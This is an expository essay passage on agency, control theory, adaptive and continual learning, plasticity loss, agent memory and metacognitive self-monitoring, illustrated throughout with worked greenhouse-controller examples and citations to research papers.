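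Another kind of test leaves the goal alone, changes what the actions do, and checks whether the system would adapt its policy. It comes from Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, whose definition of an agent Miehling and colleagues built on. In one example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The ice makes the mouse slip in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

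$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four. Setting off to the left now gives the 0.70 chance. The mouse is an agent if it would switch once it was aware of the change. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

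Kenton and colleagues also consider a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat counts as an agent when combined with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning and conclude that the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

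This definition's implications for a planner are less clear, because the result depends on how the planner receives information about the change. The mouse can learn from repeated trials, and an experimenter can tell a person about the change. The greenhouse planner can't learn, but an engineer could enter a new number. If each unit of heat now added four degrees instead of two, the planner would immediately reduce its setting to 0.75, whereas the table has nowhere to enter the number. But one could argue that entering the number redesigns the planner rather than informing it. A frozen language model is also a difficult case, because it might choose a different action if someone described the change in its context.

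### Does good control require a model?

Some researchers have tried to prove that any successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. The best-known attempt is Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, so that the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator takes one definite action in each state of the system.

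The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator was not optimal. Every action that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and the regulator might as well always take the same action. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state, a model of the system.

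This is a much weaker claim than the title. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Richens and colleagues point out that the rule can also be trivial, assigning the same action to every state. Low entropy doesn't guarantee good results. If a greenhouse ends every hour at 18 °C, the entropy is zero, so its controller is optimal by this measure even though it misses the target by two degrees every time.

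Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator. They call a regulator good if, from some starting conditions, it and its surroundings stay within an acceptable range forever. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently as it receives new information.

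But this applies even to a doorstop. It has only one state, so its "belief" that the door is somewhere acceptable never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases and say that some models are trivial. They also say that the model is partly the observer's, because the observer chooses what counts as the agent and what its goal is. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) make a similar point about Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their motors directly. These can appear to pursue a goal without any internal model.

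Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. It applies to controllers that respond to their own errors. If such a controller eventually follows a signal with no error, and still does so after modest changes in the equipment, it must contain a model of the process that generates the signal (Wonham, 2018, *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*).

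That model can be very simple. To follow a constant target, a controller needs only an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. Suppose the greenhouse controller has one and adds half a unit of heat for each degree of accumulated shortfall. If $b$ is really 0.3, the first hour ends at 18 °C. The controller then applies 2.5 units instead of 1.5, and every later hour ends at exactly 20 °C, even though its equation still uses 0.1 for $b$ and predicts 22 °C each time.

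This is possible because the internal model principle requires a model of the outside signals, not of the greenhouse. In the home thermostat example from *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), the principle requires a model of whatever generates the temperature schedule and the weather, while knowledge of the room and heater only helps to stabilise and shape the response. The principle therefore doesn't prove that a controller must predict the effects of its own actions. The integrator also does slightly more than act on predictions, since past outcomes have a lasting effect on its running total.

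An integrator can correct an error only after it occurs, while a controller that predicts the effect of a disturbance can prevent the error. Conant and Ashby illustrate this with a cow. Part of its brain increases heat production when its blood gets colder, but its skin also senses cold air, so its body starts to produce more heat before its blood temperature falls.

The principle also depends on technical assumptions. Sontag's *Adaptation Implies Internal Model* describes it as a "mold" for many possible theorems rather than a single theorem. Some extra condition is necessary, because a system that always outputs zero has perfectly steady output but contains no model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, by Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), found one of the usual assumptions difficult to motivate. It also showed that an observer can interpret the internal model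 as a set of beliefs, but these beliefs change over time regardless of what the controller observes.

### Agents with many goals

The case for a world model is stronger when a system has to pursue many goals. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This contrasts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit representations, because the world is its own best model.

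They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and transition probabilities that don't change. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal, such as cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charging station. For every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance, so $\delta$ limits how far it can fall short of an ideal agent.

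The proof shows how to work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. For example, suppose the wind leaves the greenhouse vent shut in 70% of hours, so 1.5 units of heat give 20 °C seven times in ten. An observer who doesn't know this can offer the agent a choice between two goals for ten such hours. The agent can aim for 20 °C in more than $r$ of them, or in at most $r$. Its first action has to show which goal it has chosen.

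When $r$ is 6, a good agent chooses "more than six", which has a 65% chance. When $r$ is 7, it switches to "at most seven", which has a 62% chance. The observer can infer from this switch that the probability is about 0.7, without looking inside the agent or asking it to predict anything.

Doing this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each true probability $P$. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is limited:

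$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If $P$ is 0.7 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals, and about 0.07 for one that can handle 101. An agent that is good at longer tasks must therefore have a more accurate model.

This doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities, since it only needs to know which action is best. The original greenhouse controller plans one hour ahead, so although it has a world model, a table of settings would work just as well.

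They also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. These results are encouraging, though the environment was very small.

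*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. For partly random agents, the proof requires $\delta$ to be less than one half, and the estimates are less accurate. The paper also showed that the agent needs to be good at a narrower set of goals than the original theorem assumed.

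These results partly answer the question about frozen policies. A frozen policy that succeeds at enough different multi-step goals must contain the information needed to predict its environment. But Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the information is there, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same. They note that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

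### When the stored value is wrong

Now suppose the gardener leaves the roof vent open, so that $b$ is really 0.3. The original controller, which has no integrator, still uses 0.1. It predicts 20 °C and applies 1.5 units, but the result is

$$18 + 2 \times 1.5 - 0.3 \times 10 = 18$$

The greenhouse loses all the heat it receives and ends the hour at 18 °C, two degrees below the target. As with the cracked pane, the controller misses by the same amount every hour.

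Removing the hourly reset wouldn't help, because the controller would measure 18 °C at the start of the next hour and do the same thing. Starting at 20 °C doesn't help either, since the temperature falls to 17.6 °C, rises to 18.1 °C and then settles at 18 °C. The controller uses each new measurement to update the greenhouse temperature, but not to correct its estimate of how fast the heat escapes.

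The controller has both the predicted 20 °C and the measured 18 °C, but it never uses the difference to change $b$, so the shortfall continues for as long as the vent stays open. Planning several hours ahead with the same equation, or using a table of settings calculated from it, would not fix this.

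## Learning from interaction

To learn, the greenhouse controller has to use its two-degree error to correct $b$. It knows how much heat it applied and where the temperature ended up, so it can work out what fraction of the temperature difference the greenhouse lost:

$$b_{\text{observed}} = \frac{T + 2u - T_{\text{next}}}{T - T_{\text{out}}} = \frac{18 + 3 - 18}{10} = 0.3$$

Suppose the controller moves its stored value halfway to the observed one after every hour. The vent stays open, and each hour starts again at 18 °C inside and 8 °C outside.

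| Hour | Stored value of $b$ | Heat applied (units) | Final temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 °C | 2 °C |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 19 °C | 1 °C |
| 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 19.5 °C | 0.5 °C |

Moving the estimate all the way to the observed value would remove its error after one hour, but only if the thermometer is accurate. If the thermometer reads half a degree low, the observed value is 0.35, and the estimate absorbs the whole mistake. Moving only halfway would halve the effect of that mistake. The step size is the fraction of the distance the estimate moves, and a large one makes learning fast but sensitive to noise.

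The integrator also removed the shortfall, by adding up past errors and leaving $b$ unchanged. The two methods give different results on a colder night. If the temperature outside drops to −2 °C, the controller that has learned that $b$ is 0.3 predicts a loss of six degrees, applies 4 units and reaches 20 °C at the first attempt. The integrator, which had settled on one unit more than the amount its equation gives, adds one unit again, applies 3 units in total and ends the hour at 18 °C. Both systems kept a lasting change from past outcomes, but the first could handle the new temperature because it had corrected its prediction.

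### Adaptive control

Control engineers call a controller that adjusts itself while running an adaptive controller. A standard design is the self-tuning regulator, which Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed in 1973. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate: update the numbers in the model, using the latest measurement.
2. Redesign: calculate a new control rule from the updated model.
3. Act: apply the action that the new rule gives, and measure the result.

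In the greenhouse, the first step moves $b$ halfway to its observed value, and the second solves the equation again for the heat that should give 20 °C. Dupoux and colleagues describe adaptive control as a method in which the system learns the model's parameters during operation, while a formula still determines the policy. Their biological example is motor adaptation, as when people relearn how to reach for something while a machine pushes on their arm.

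The second step treats the estimate as exact. This keeps the calculation simple, but it means the controller never chooses an action to improve the estimate.

### Why good control produces poor data

So far the controller has had one unknown. Now suppose the gardener installs a new heater, and the controller also has to estimate $g$, the number of degrees that each unit of heat adds:

$$T_{\text{next}} - T = g\,u - b\,(T - T_{\text{out}})$$

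The true values are still $g = 2$ and $b = 0.3$, but the controller estimates them as 1.6 and 0.2. From these estimates, it calculates that it needs 2.5 units of heat. By coincidence, the true values require the same amount, so every hour ends at exactly 20 °C, as predicted. The controller therefore has no prediction error it can use to correct its estimates.

The mistake appears when the weather changes. At −2 °C outside, the controller applies 3.75 units and ends the hour at 19.5 °C.

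The system could have found the true values earlier by varying the heat. An hour at 3 units would have ended at 21 °C instead of the predicted 20.8 °C. The results at 2.5 and 3 units give two equations, and only $g = 2$ and $b = 0.3$ satisfy both.

Control engineers call data that vary enough to determine all the unknowns persistently exciting. The usual condition is that, for some window length $N$ and some positive number $\alpha$, every window satisfies

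$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+N} \phi_k \phi_k^{\top} \succeq \alpha I, \qquad \phi_k = \begin{pmatrix} u_k \\ -(T_k - T_{\text{out},k}) \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\phi_k$ contains the two quantities that multiply the unknowns in hour $k$. The condition guarantees that any mistake in the estimates produces a noticeable prediction error somewhere in the window. In the settled greenhouse, $\phi_k$ is (2.5, −10) every hour. The estimate of $g$ is 0.4 too low and the estimate of $b$ is 0.1 too low, and these errors cancel in the prediction, since $2.5 \times 0.4 = 10 \times 0.1$. When $b$ was the only unknown, no other error could cancel the error in $b$, so a constant heater setting was enough.

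Good control tends to work against learning, because a controller that holds everything steady stops producing the variation that its estimates depend on. If measurements are noisy, the estimates can then drift far while the temperature looks fine, and an unsupervised controller can suddenly fail as a result.

### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum pointed out around 1960 that an action can both steer a system towards a target and probe the system to find out how it works. He called the problem of balancing these two aims dual control.

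Suppose the controller with the wrong pair of values knows that it will be −2 °C outside in the next hour. If it applies 2.5 units now, it hits the target this hour and misses by half a degree in the next, so its squared errors add up to 0.25. If it applies 2.6 units, this hour ends at 20.2 °C instead of the 20.16 °C its equation predicted. With a perfect thermometer, the controller can calculate both unknowns from that difference and apply the correct 4 units in the next hour, so its squared errors add up to 0.04. With a real thermometer, it would need to make a larger change in heating to learn the values, which might add more squared error than it removed.

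A self-tuning regulator would never choose 2.6 units, because it treats its estimates as certain and so assigns no value to learning more. A dual controller keeps a probability for each possible pair of values. When it compares actions, it includes how much the resulting measurement would improve its later choices. Engineers can rarely calculate the best such policy exactly, because the number of possible future measurements grows with every step. They usually use approximations, such as adding small deliberate variations to the action.

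### Learning in training and learning in use

Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice, called exploration versus exploitation. This training is clearly learning from interaction, but developers usually freeze the policy before release. In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this approach "train-then-fix". Their examples include the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and experimental fusion reactors.

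Some researchers argue that AI systems should keep learning after release if they still receive a trustworthy reward signal and work in surroundings too complex for them to find the best policy. These surroundings can change because of the system's own actions, outside causes such as wear and weather, or a new goal set by people. The system can also meet situations that training never covered. On a simulated pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction built up, but a policy that kept learning did not.

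The commercial evidence is encouraging but limited. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learns from the results of matching drivers with passengers. Every match moves a driver and changes which matches are possible later, so the system partly creates the changes it has to adapt to. Lyft's researchers credited it with over $30 million in extra annual revenue. They tested it by switching back and forth between policies in live use, which is a reasonably strong design. Cursor Tab, a program that suggests code, trains on users' responses and releases a new version after about two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Those figures don't separate the benefit of updating so often from the benefit of training on user feedback at all.

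Behdin and colleagues also consider the objection that periodic retraining already makes deployed systems adaptive. They accept that retraining is a learning rule, but complain that people usually decide when to do it, whereas the system itself could discover a better time and direction for the change.

Another objection is that developers can test a frozen policy thoroughly before they release it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes. That is true, but a changing policy is still hard to test, since results for one version may not apply to the next. Behdin and colleagues recommend testing the policy throughout its use and keeping a fixed policy ready as a fallback.

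Some systems gain nothing from further learning. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, for example, and a program that already plays it perfectly can't improve.

### When the best agents never stop learning

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) made this distinction exact in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. Informally, a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if "the best agents never stop learning". The formal definition begins with a set of policies called a basis. For a neural network, the basis could contain one policy for every possible setting of the weights, and for the greenhouse, one for every value of $b$.

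A learning rule selects a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning once it will always act like the same member. A continual learner never stops learning. A problem is continual if all the agents that perform best on it are continual learners.

If the vent stays open forever, a controller can settle on 0.3 and stop revising it, so the problem is not continual. If panes keep cracking and the gardener keeps replacing them, any fixed value will eventually be wrong, so the best controllers must keep revising theirs.

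Abel and colleagues illustrated the idea with an experiment on Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation. The agent moved through one of ten small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At each step, there was a one in a thousand chance that the world would switch to another, with no signal to the agent. One version of the agent kept its step size at 0.1, and the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size earned more reward on average. The researchers called this conclusion "unsurprising", which seems fair, because the second version stopped adapting while the world kept changing.

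Under this definition, whether an agent is still learning depends on the choice of basis, a difficulty that Abel and colleagues acknowledge. If an engineer chooses a basis whose members are complete controllers, including their rules for revising $b$, the greenhouse controller is a single member that never changes, even while its stored value goes from 0.1 to 0.25. Abel and colleagues answer that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because engineers decide what kind of policy to build and how to search for a good one. This answer works well for a network that updates its weights, but it is less helpful for a language model, where the weights and the context are both reasonable places to look for learning.

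### Loss of plasticity

A neural network that keeps updating its weights may still become worse at learning. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn. The researchers trained image-recognition networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not become harder over time, so falling accuracy meant the networks were learning less well. They reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind of model, and some did worse.

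In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to a hundred. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training improved accuracy at first but began to reduce it after 40 kinds, and by the end the older network was 5% less accurate than the new one.

In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. More surprisingly, it also failed when the friction stayed the same. It improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt. Even with constant friction, the robot's own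 behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive. Dohare and colleagues therefore tried continual backpropagation, which is ordinary training that also keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. This preserved the networks' ability to learn in all three experiments, though in the robot experiment it also needed a slight penalty on large weights.

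These networks were small by current standards, and tasks rarely change suddenly outside a laboratory. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether the sudden changes caused networks to lose their ability to learn. When they blended each task into the next, for example by mixing the old and new training examples in changing proportions, networks stayed able to learn for longer. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, while a sudden change can leave the network stuck at a poor solution.

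Sudden changes of task can't fully explain why models become slower to learn, though. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on eight languages in rotation, using 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of one language before moving to the next. After every full rotation, they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. All eight models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. So did three small models trained on a constant mixture of the languages, with no changes of task.

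Larger models lasted longer. The number of language blocks before the decline began was roughly

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents individual tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore postpones the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with a billion parameters would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This is roughly consistent with a 2025 study by other researchers, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens.

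Still, the formula extrapolates from models that are tiny compared with the largest ones in use, and the measured effects were fairly small. The models learned somewhat more slowly, but they did not fail the way the robot did. They also learned from text, not from the outcomes of actions.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of simulated robots. The noise could speed up plasticity loss on hard tasks but help prevent it on easy ones. In the noisiest and hardest settings, the main problem was that the agents' estimates of future reward, which they revise partly on the basis of other estimates, became unstable. A system can therefore stop improving without having lost plasticity.

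Nobody has found a single cause of the decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues checked for inactive units, large weights and abnormal attention patterns, and none of these consistently matched it. *AltNet* (2025) notes that without a known cause, it is hard to determine directly whether a particular system can still learn.

### Context, notes and temporary weights

The frozen language model in the greenhouse can't lose plasticity in this way, because its weights never change. But the corrections it makes during the day disappear when the harness clears the context at midnight.

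Strictly, in-context learning alone is not learning from interaction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it suffers from "long-term memory loss". There is still a good case for calling it learning. *Nested Learning* (2025) uses the term for a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a context, whatever the model's design. Behdin and colleagues say that it could in principle be a continual learning rule, with the context acting as a changing internal state. If a system's context were never cleared, the objection that its learning doesn't last would largely disappear. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a limited context could support enough exploration, or let the system work out which of its earlier actions led to a reward.

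The word "lasting" does not specify how long a change must persist. If a controller runs for only one day, a correction that persists until the end of that day lasts as long as the controller is in use. It is probably fairest to state the period and say that the frozen model learns within a day but not across days.

A note that the harness saves and reloads can carry a correction into later sessions. One can object that the model itself is unchanged and has only received a reminder. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, a 2026 paper, makes this objection in its title. The objection is right about the model alone. But deleting the note removes the correction, just as restoring old weights removes a correction stored in the weights. If the system includes the harness, it meets the definition of learning when a note based on its own outcomes changes its later actions.

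The content of the note still matters. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language model agents, distinguishes storing records from drawing general lessons from them. "1.5 units gave 18 °C" is a record, useful mainly when the same conditions return. "The greenhouse loses 30% of the difference each hour" is a lesson that also gives the right setting on a colder night.

Experiments suggest that written memory often helps only a little and sometimes does harm. *XferAgent* (2026) tested a method that passes experience from one agent to another. Agents using it completed 88.7% of 274 simulated household tasks, compared with 84.7% without memory, a difference of about 11 tasks. They solved 53.3% of 60 programming problems, compared with 50% without memory, a difference of two problems. Both results come from single runs, so the second could easily be chance. On a set of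 questions for AI assistants, all the competing memory methods did worse than no memory when they used a model called Luna.

The results are about transfer, and transfer between agents is a strange case under the definition used here. An agent that receives another agent's notes may improve without having acted. In that case, it has not learned from its own interaction, but the two agents, taken together as one system, have learned.

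However, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. As their stores of notes grow, they retrieve irrelevant or outdated ones, and old lessons can make them worse when the tasks change. For example, an agent that relied on its note about the open vent would overheat the greenhouse once the gardener had closed the vent. *Learning on the Job* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for reporting success on a single attempt without checking whether the agent could repeat it, and for not separating what the agent learned from experience from what somebody told it. Both problems make it hard to tell how much of a reported gain comes from learning from interaction.

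A weight update counts as learning from interaction when the system keeps it and it resulted from the effects of the system's own actions. In test-time training, a system briefly trains on the material it is given before it answers. If it then restores its old weights, it has learned no more across days than the frozen model. Similarly, in the Vietnamese experiment, the copies learned some Vietnamese, but the original models did not, because the experimenters discarded every copy. Even a permanent update may not qualify, since training on a user's document is learning from text rather than from the effects of the system's actions.

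### Plasticity and empowerment

Plasticity has a second meaning that is more about agency than learning. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues use it to mean how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Empowerment, an older idea, is how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes. For example, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than a car with an empty one.

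Both definitions need a measure of influence with a direction, which mutual information doesn't have. They use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. For two sequences $X$ and $Y$ of length $n$, it is

$$I(X_{1:n} \to Y_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_{1:i};\, Y_i \mid Y_{1:i-1})$$

Each term is the number of bits that the $X$ values so far provide about the next $Y$ value, beyond what the earlier $Y$ values already provided. If $Y$ is a perfectly regular alternation, its own past is enough to predict it, so nothing flows into it from $X$. Abel and colleagues generalise the measure so that the two sequences can cover different stretches of time. With $O$ for the observations and $A$ for the actions, their definitions are

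$$\text{plasticity} = \max_{e}\, I(O \to A), \qquad \text{empowerment} = \max_{\lambda}\, I(A \to O)$$

where $e$ ranges over a chosen set of environments and $\lambda$ over a chosen set of agents. For one agent in one environment, there is nothing to maximise over.

The mirror in the title comes from a symmetry between agent and environment. An agent turns observations into actions and an environment turns actions into observations, so swapping the two leaves the mathematics unchanged. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob equals Bob's responsiveness to Alice. It follows that no agent, however capable, has any empowerment in an environment that ignores its actions.

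A conservation law, which extends an earlier result by Massey, connects the two quantities. The total information that the actions and observations share is the sum of what flows in each direction:

$$I(A; O) = I(A \to O) + I(O \to A)$$

The second term measures only how much observations influence later actions. Two sequences cannot share more information than either one can hold, so the sum of the two terms is limited, and an agent cannot maximize both over the same period.

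Suppose a controller commands a roof vent to open or shut every hour, then reads whether the vent is open or shut. Each command and each reading can carry one bit. In the first case, the vent's motor is unplugged, and each hour the wind leaves the vent open or shut at random, with equal probability. If the controller repeats each reading as its next command, one bit an hour flows from readings to commands after the first hour, and nothing flows back. In the second case, the motor is connected, the vent always obeys, and the controller chooses each command by tossing a coin. One bit an hour then flows from commands to readings, but the readings contain only the controller's own commands, so they can't influence it.

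Abel and colleagues give a similar example with a mouse in a row of rooms. At one end, the light flickers at random, and at the other, the mouse has complete control of it. If the odds behind the flickering slowly change, a mouse that stays where it controls the light can never find out. It could still alternate between the rooms, because the limit applies only to influence in both directions over the same period.

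One suggested definition of an agent requires a system to have some plasticity and some empowerment. Agency then includes responsiveness to observations, which is much less than the learning that Hafez and colleagues reserve for intelligence.

The greenhouse example shows the difference between plasticity and learning. Suppose a coin toss at dawn decides whether the vent will be open or shut all day. The controller that revises $b$ starts with 1.5 units and then applies either 1.5 or 2, depending on the first hour's result. One bit of information passes from its observations to its actions, so its plasticity is one bit. Now suppose the controller that never revises $b$ runs without the hourly reset. After the first hour, it measures either 20 °C or 18 °C and applies 0.6 or 1.5 units, respectively. Its plasticity is also one bit, although it has learned nothing.

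If the vent is certain to be open, even the controller that learns scores zero, because its observations could not have been different. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this puzzling result occurs in every fully deterministic environment.

They suggest a variation that measures how much observations influence the agent's policy, rather than its actions. If each value of $b$ is a separate policy, then on the day of the coin toss this version gives one bit to the controller that revises $b$ and zero to the one that doesn't. This is much closer to measuring learning from interaction. But it would also count a change that disappeared an hour later. It would count changes for the worse too, so a controller that moved $b$ in the wrong direction after every error would also score one bit.

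## Monitoring whether learning is working

A sensible learning rule can make a controller worse. Suppose a faulty timer opens the greenhouse's roof vent one hour and shuts it the next, so the true value of $b$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.1. Each hour still starts at 18 °C inside and 8 °C outside. After each hour, the controller still moves its stored value of $b$ halfway to the observed value. A negative error means the greenhouse ended up too warm.

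| Hour | Vent | Stored value of $b$ | Heat applied (units) | Final temperature | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | 0.1 | 1.5 | 18 °C | 2 °C |
| 2 | Shut | 0.2 | 2 | 21 °C | −1 °C |
| 3 | Open | 0.15 | 1.75 | 18.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 4 | Shut | 0.225 | 2.13 | 21.25 °C | −1.25 °C |
| Much later | Open | 0.167 | 1.83 | 18.67 °C | 1.33 °C |
| Much later | Shut | 0.233 | 2.17 | 21.33 °C | −1.33 °C |

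A controller that kept $b$ at 0.2, the average of the two true values, would miss by only 1.0 °C. The learner does worse because each correction suits the position the vent has just left. If the step size is $a$, the size of the error in degrees settles at

$$\frac{2}{2-a}$$

which is 1.33 for a half step and 2 for a full one. Any step size above zero is worse than keeping 0.2.

A system in this position could measure three different things about itself:

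1. Confidence: how likely a particular answer or action is to turn out right.
2. A drop in performance: whether recent results are worse than earlier ones.
3. The effect of learning: whether its updates make its results better than they would be without them.

People often call all of these self-monitoring, but a system can do the first two well without detecting whether its learning works. The greenhouse controller could predict every hour that it had no chance of ending within one degree of the target, and it would be right every time. An alarm for drops in performance would go off in the week the timer broke and then stop, because performance would be equally bad in every later week.

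Learning can also be working well when the error is steady. Suppose a storm gradually loosens the panes, so $b$ rises by 0.01 every hour. The learner's error settles at 0.2 °C, but if the controller stopped learning then, it would miss by 1.2 °C ten hours later. Learning is essential here and harmful with the faulty timer, yet the error is flat in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the learner with a copy that doesn't learn.

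In the greenhouse, this comparison takes almost no extra work. Once the controller has worked out the true $b$ for an hour, it can calculate how far off any other stored value would have been. The comparison is much harder for a robot that has learned to take a different corridor, because it never observes what would have happened in the old one.

### How people judge their own learning

Psychologists study self-monitoring as part of metacognition, which *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (Conway-Smith, 2026) defines as the capacity of cognition to monitor and control its own processes. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided cognitive processes into an object level, which deals with the task, and a meta level. The meta level monitors the object level by receiving information from it and controls it by sending instructions back.

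A student memorising French vocabulary is working at the object level. She is monitoring when she judges which words she will remember, and exercising control when she decides to go over some of them again. In the greenhouse, revising $b$ is object-level work, while changing the step size would be control. A system can have control without monitoring, such as a timetable that halves the step size every day, or monitoring without control, such as an alarm that nobody acts on.

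A judgement of learning is a person's rating, after studying an item, of how confident they are that they will recall it later. These ratings are much more accurate after a delay. Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky found in 1991 that their correlation with later recall was about 0.9 when people waited before judging, but only about 0.4 when they judged immediately. Immediate ratings are probably less accurate because an item still in short-term memory seems easy to recall. Ease is often a useful cue, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* warns that in hurried reasoning it can make people feel they are right when they are not.

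Judging one's own understanding more accurately can lead to better study. Students who wrote keywords for a text some time after reading it judged their understanding more accurately than other students did. They also chose more effectively what to reread and scored higher on the final test.

Psychologists disagree about how people use these judgements. According to discrepancy-reduction models, a student sets a desired level of knowledge and spends the most time on whatever is furthest from it. This would be a poor strategy for material the student cannot learn, since the gap would never close and the student would never stop studying it.

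Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argued that these models could not explain newer data. For example, Lisa Son and Janet Metcalfe had found in 2000 that students who were short of time spent more of it on the easier items. Metcalfe and Kornell proposed instead that people skip what they already know, start with what they almost know, and stop when they feel they are no longer making progress. The decision to stop depends on how fast people think they are learning rather than how much they know, so a student who has made no progress on a word for ten minutes moves on even if she still doesn't know it.

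### Measuring confidence separately from skill

Confidence can be good or bad in two ways. Calibration is how closely it matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated system is right 80% of the time when it gives 80% confidence. Sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone with perfect sensitivity but terrible calibration, who is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every wrong one.

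Sensitivity is difficult to compare because it depends on skill. Someone with clearer evidence has more to go on when choosing an answer, and also when rating it. Psychologists therefore measure skill first, using a quantity called $d'$. Suppose a controller has to judge from a noisy pressure reading whether the vent is open. It answers "open" in 84% of the hours when the vent is open and in 16% of the hours when it is shut. Then

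$$d' = z(0.84) - z(0.16) \approx 1 - (-1) = 2$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The typical readings for an open and a shut vent are therefore two standard deviations apart.

Meta-$d'$ puts confidence on the same scale as $d'$. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer, who used all the available evidence, would have needed to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-$d'$ is 1.5 and $d'$ is 2, their ratio, called the M-ratio, is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers. The method assumes that the evidence follows normal curves, and recent work has questioned whether the M-ratio is completely independent of skill.

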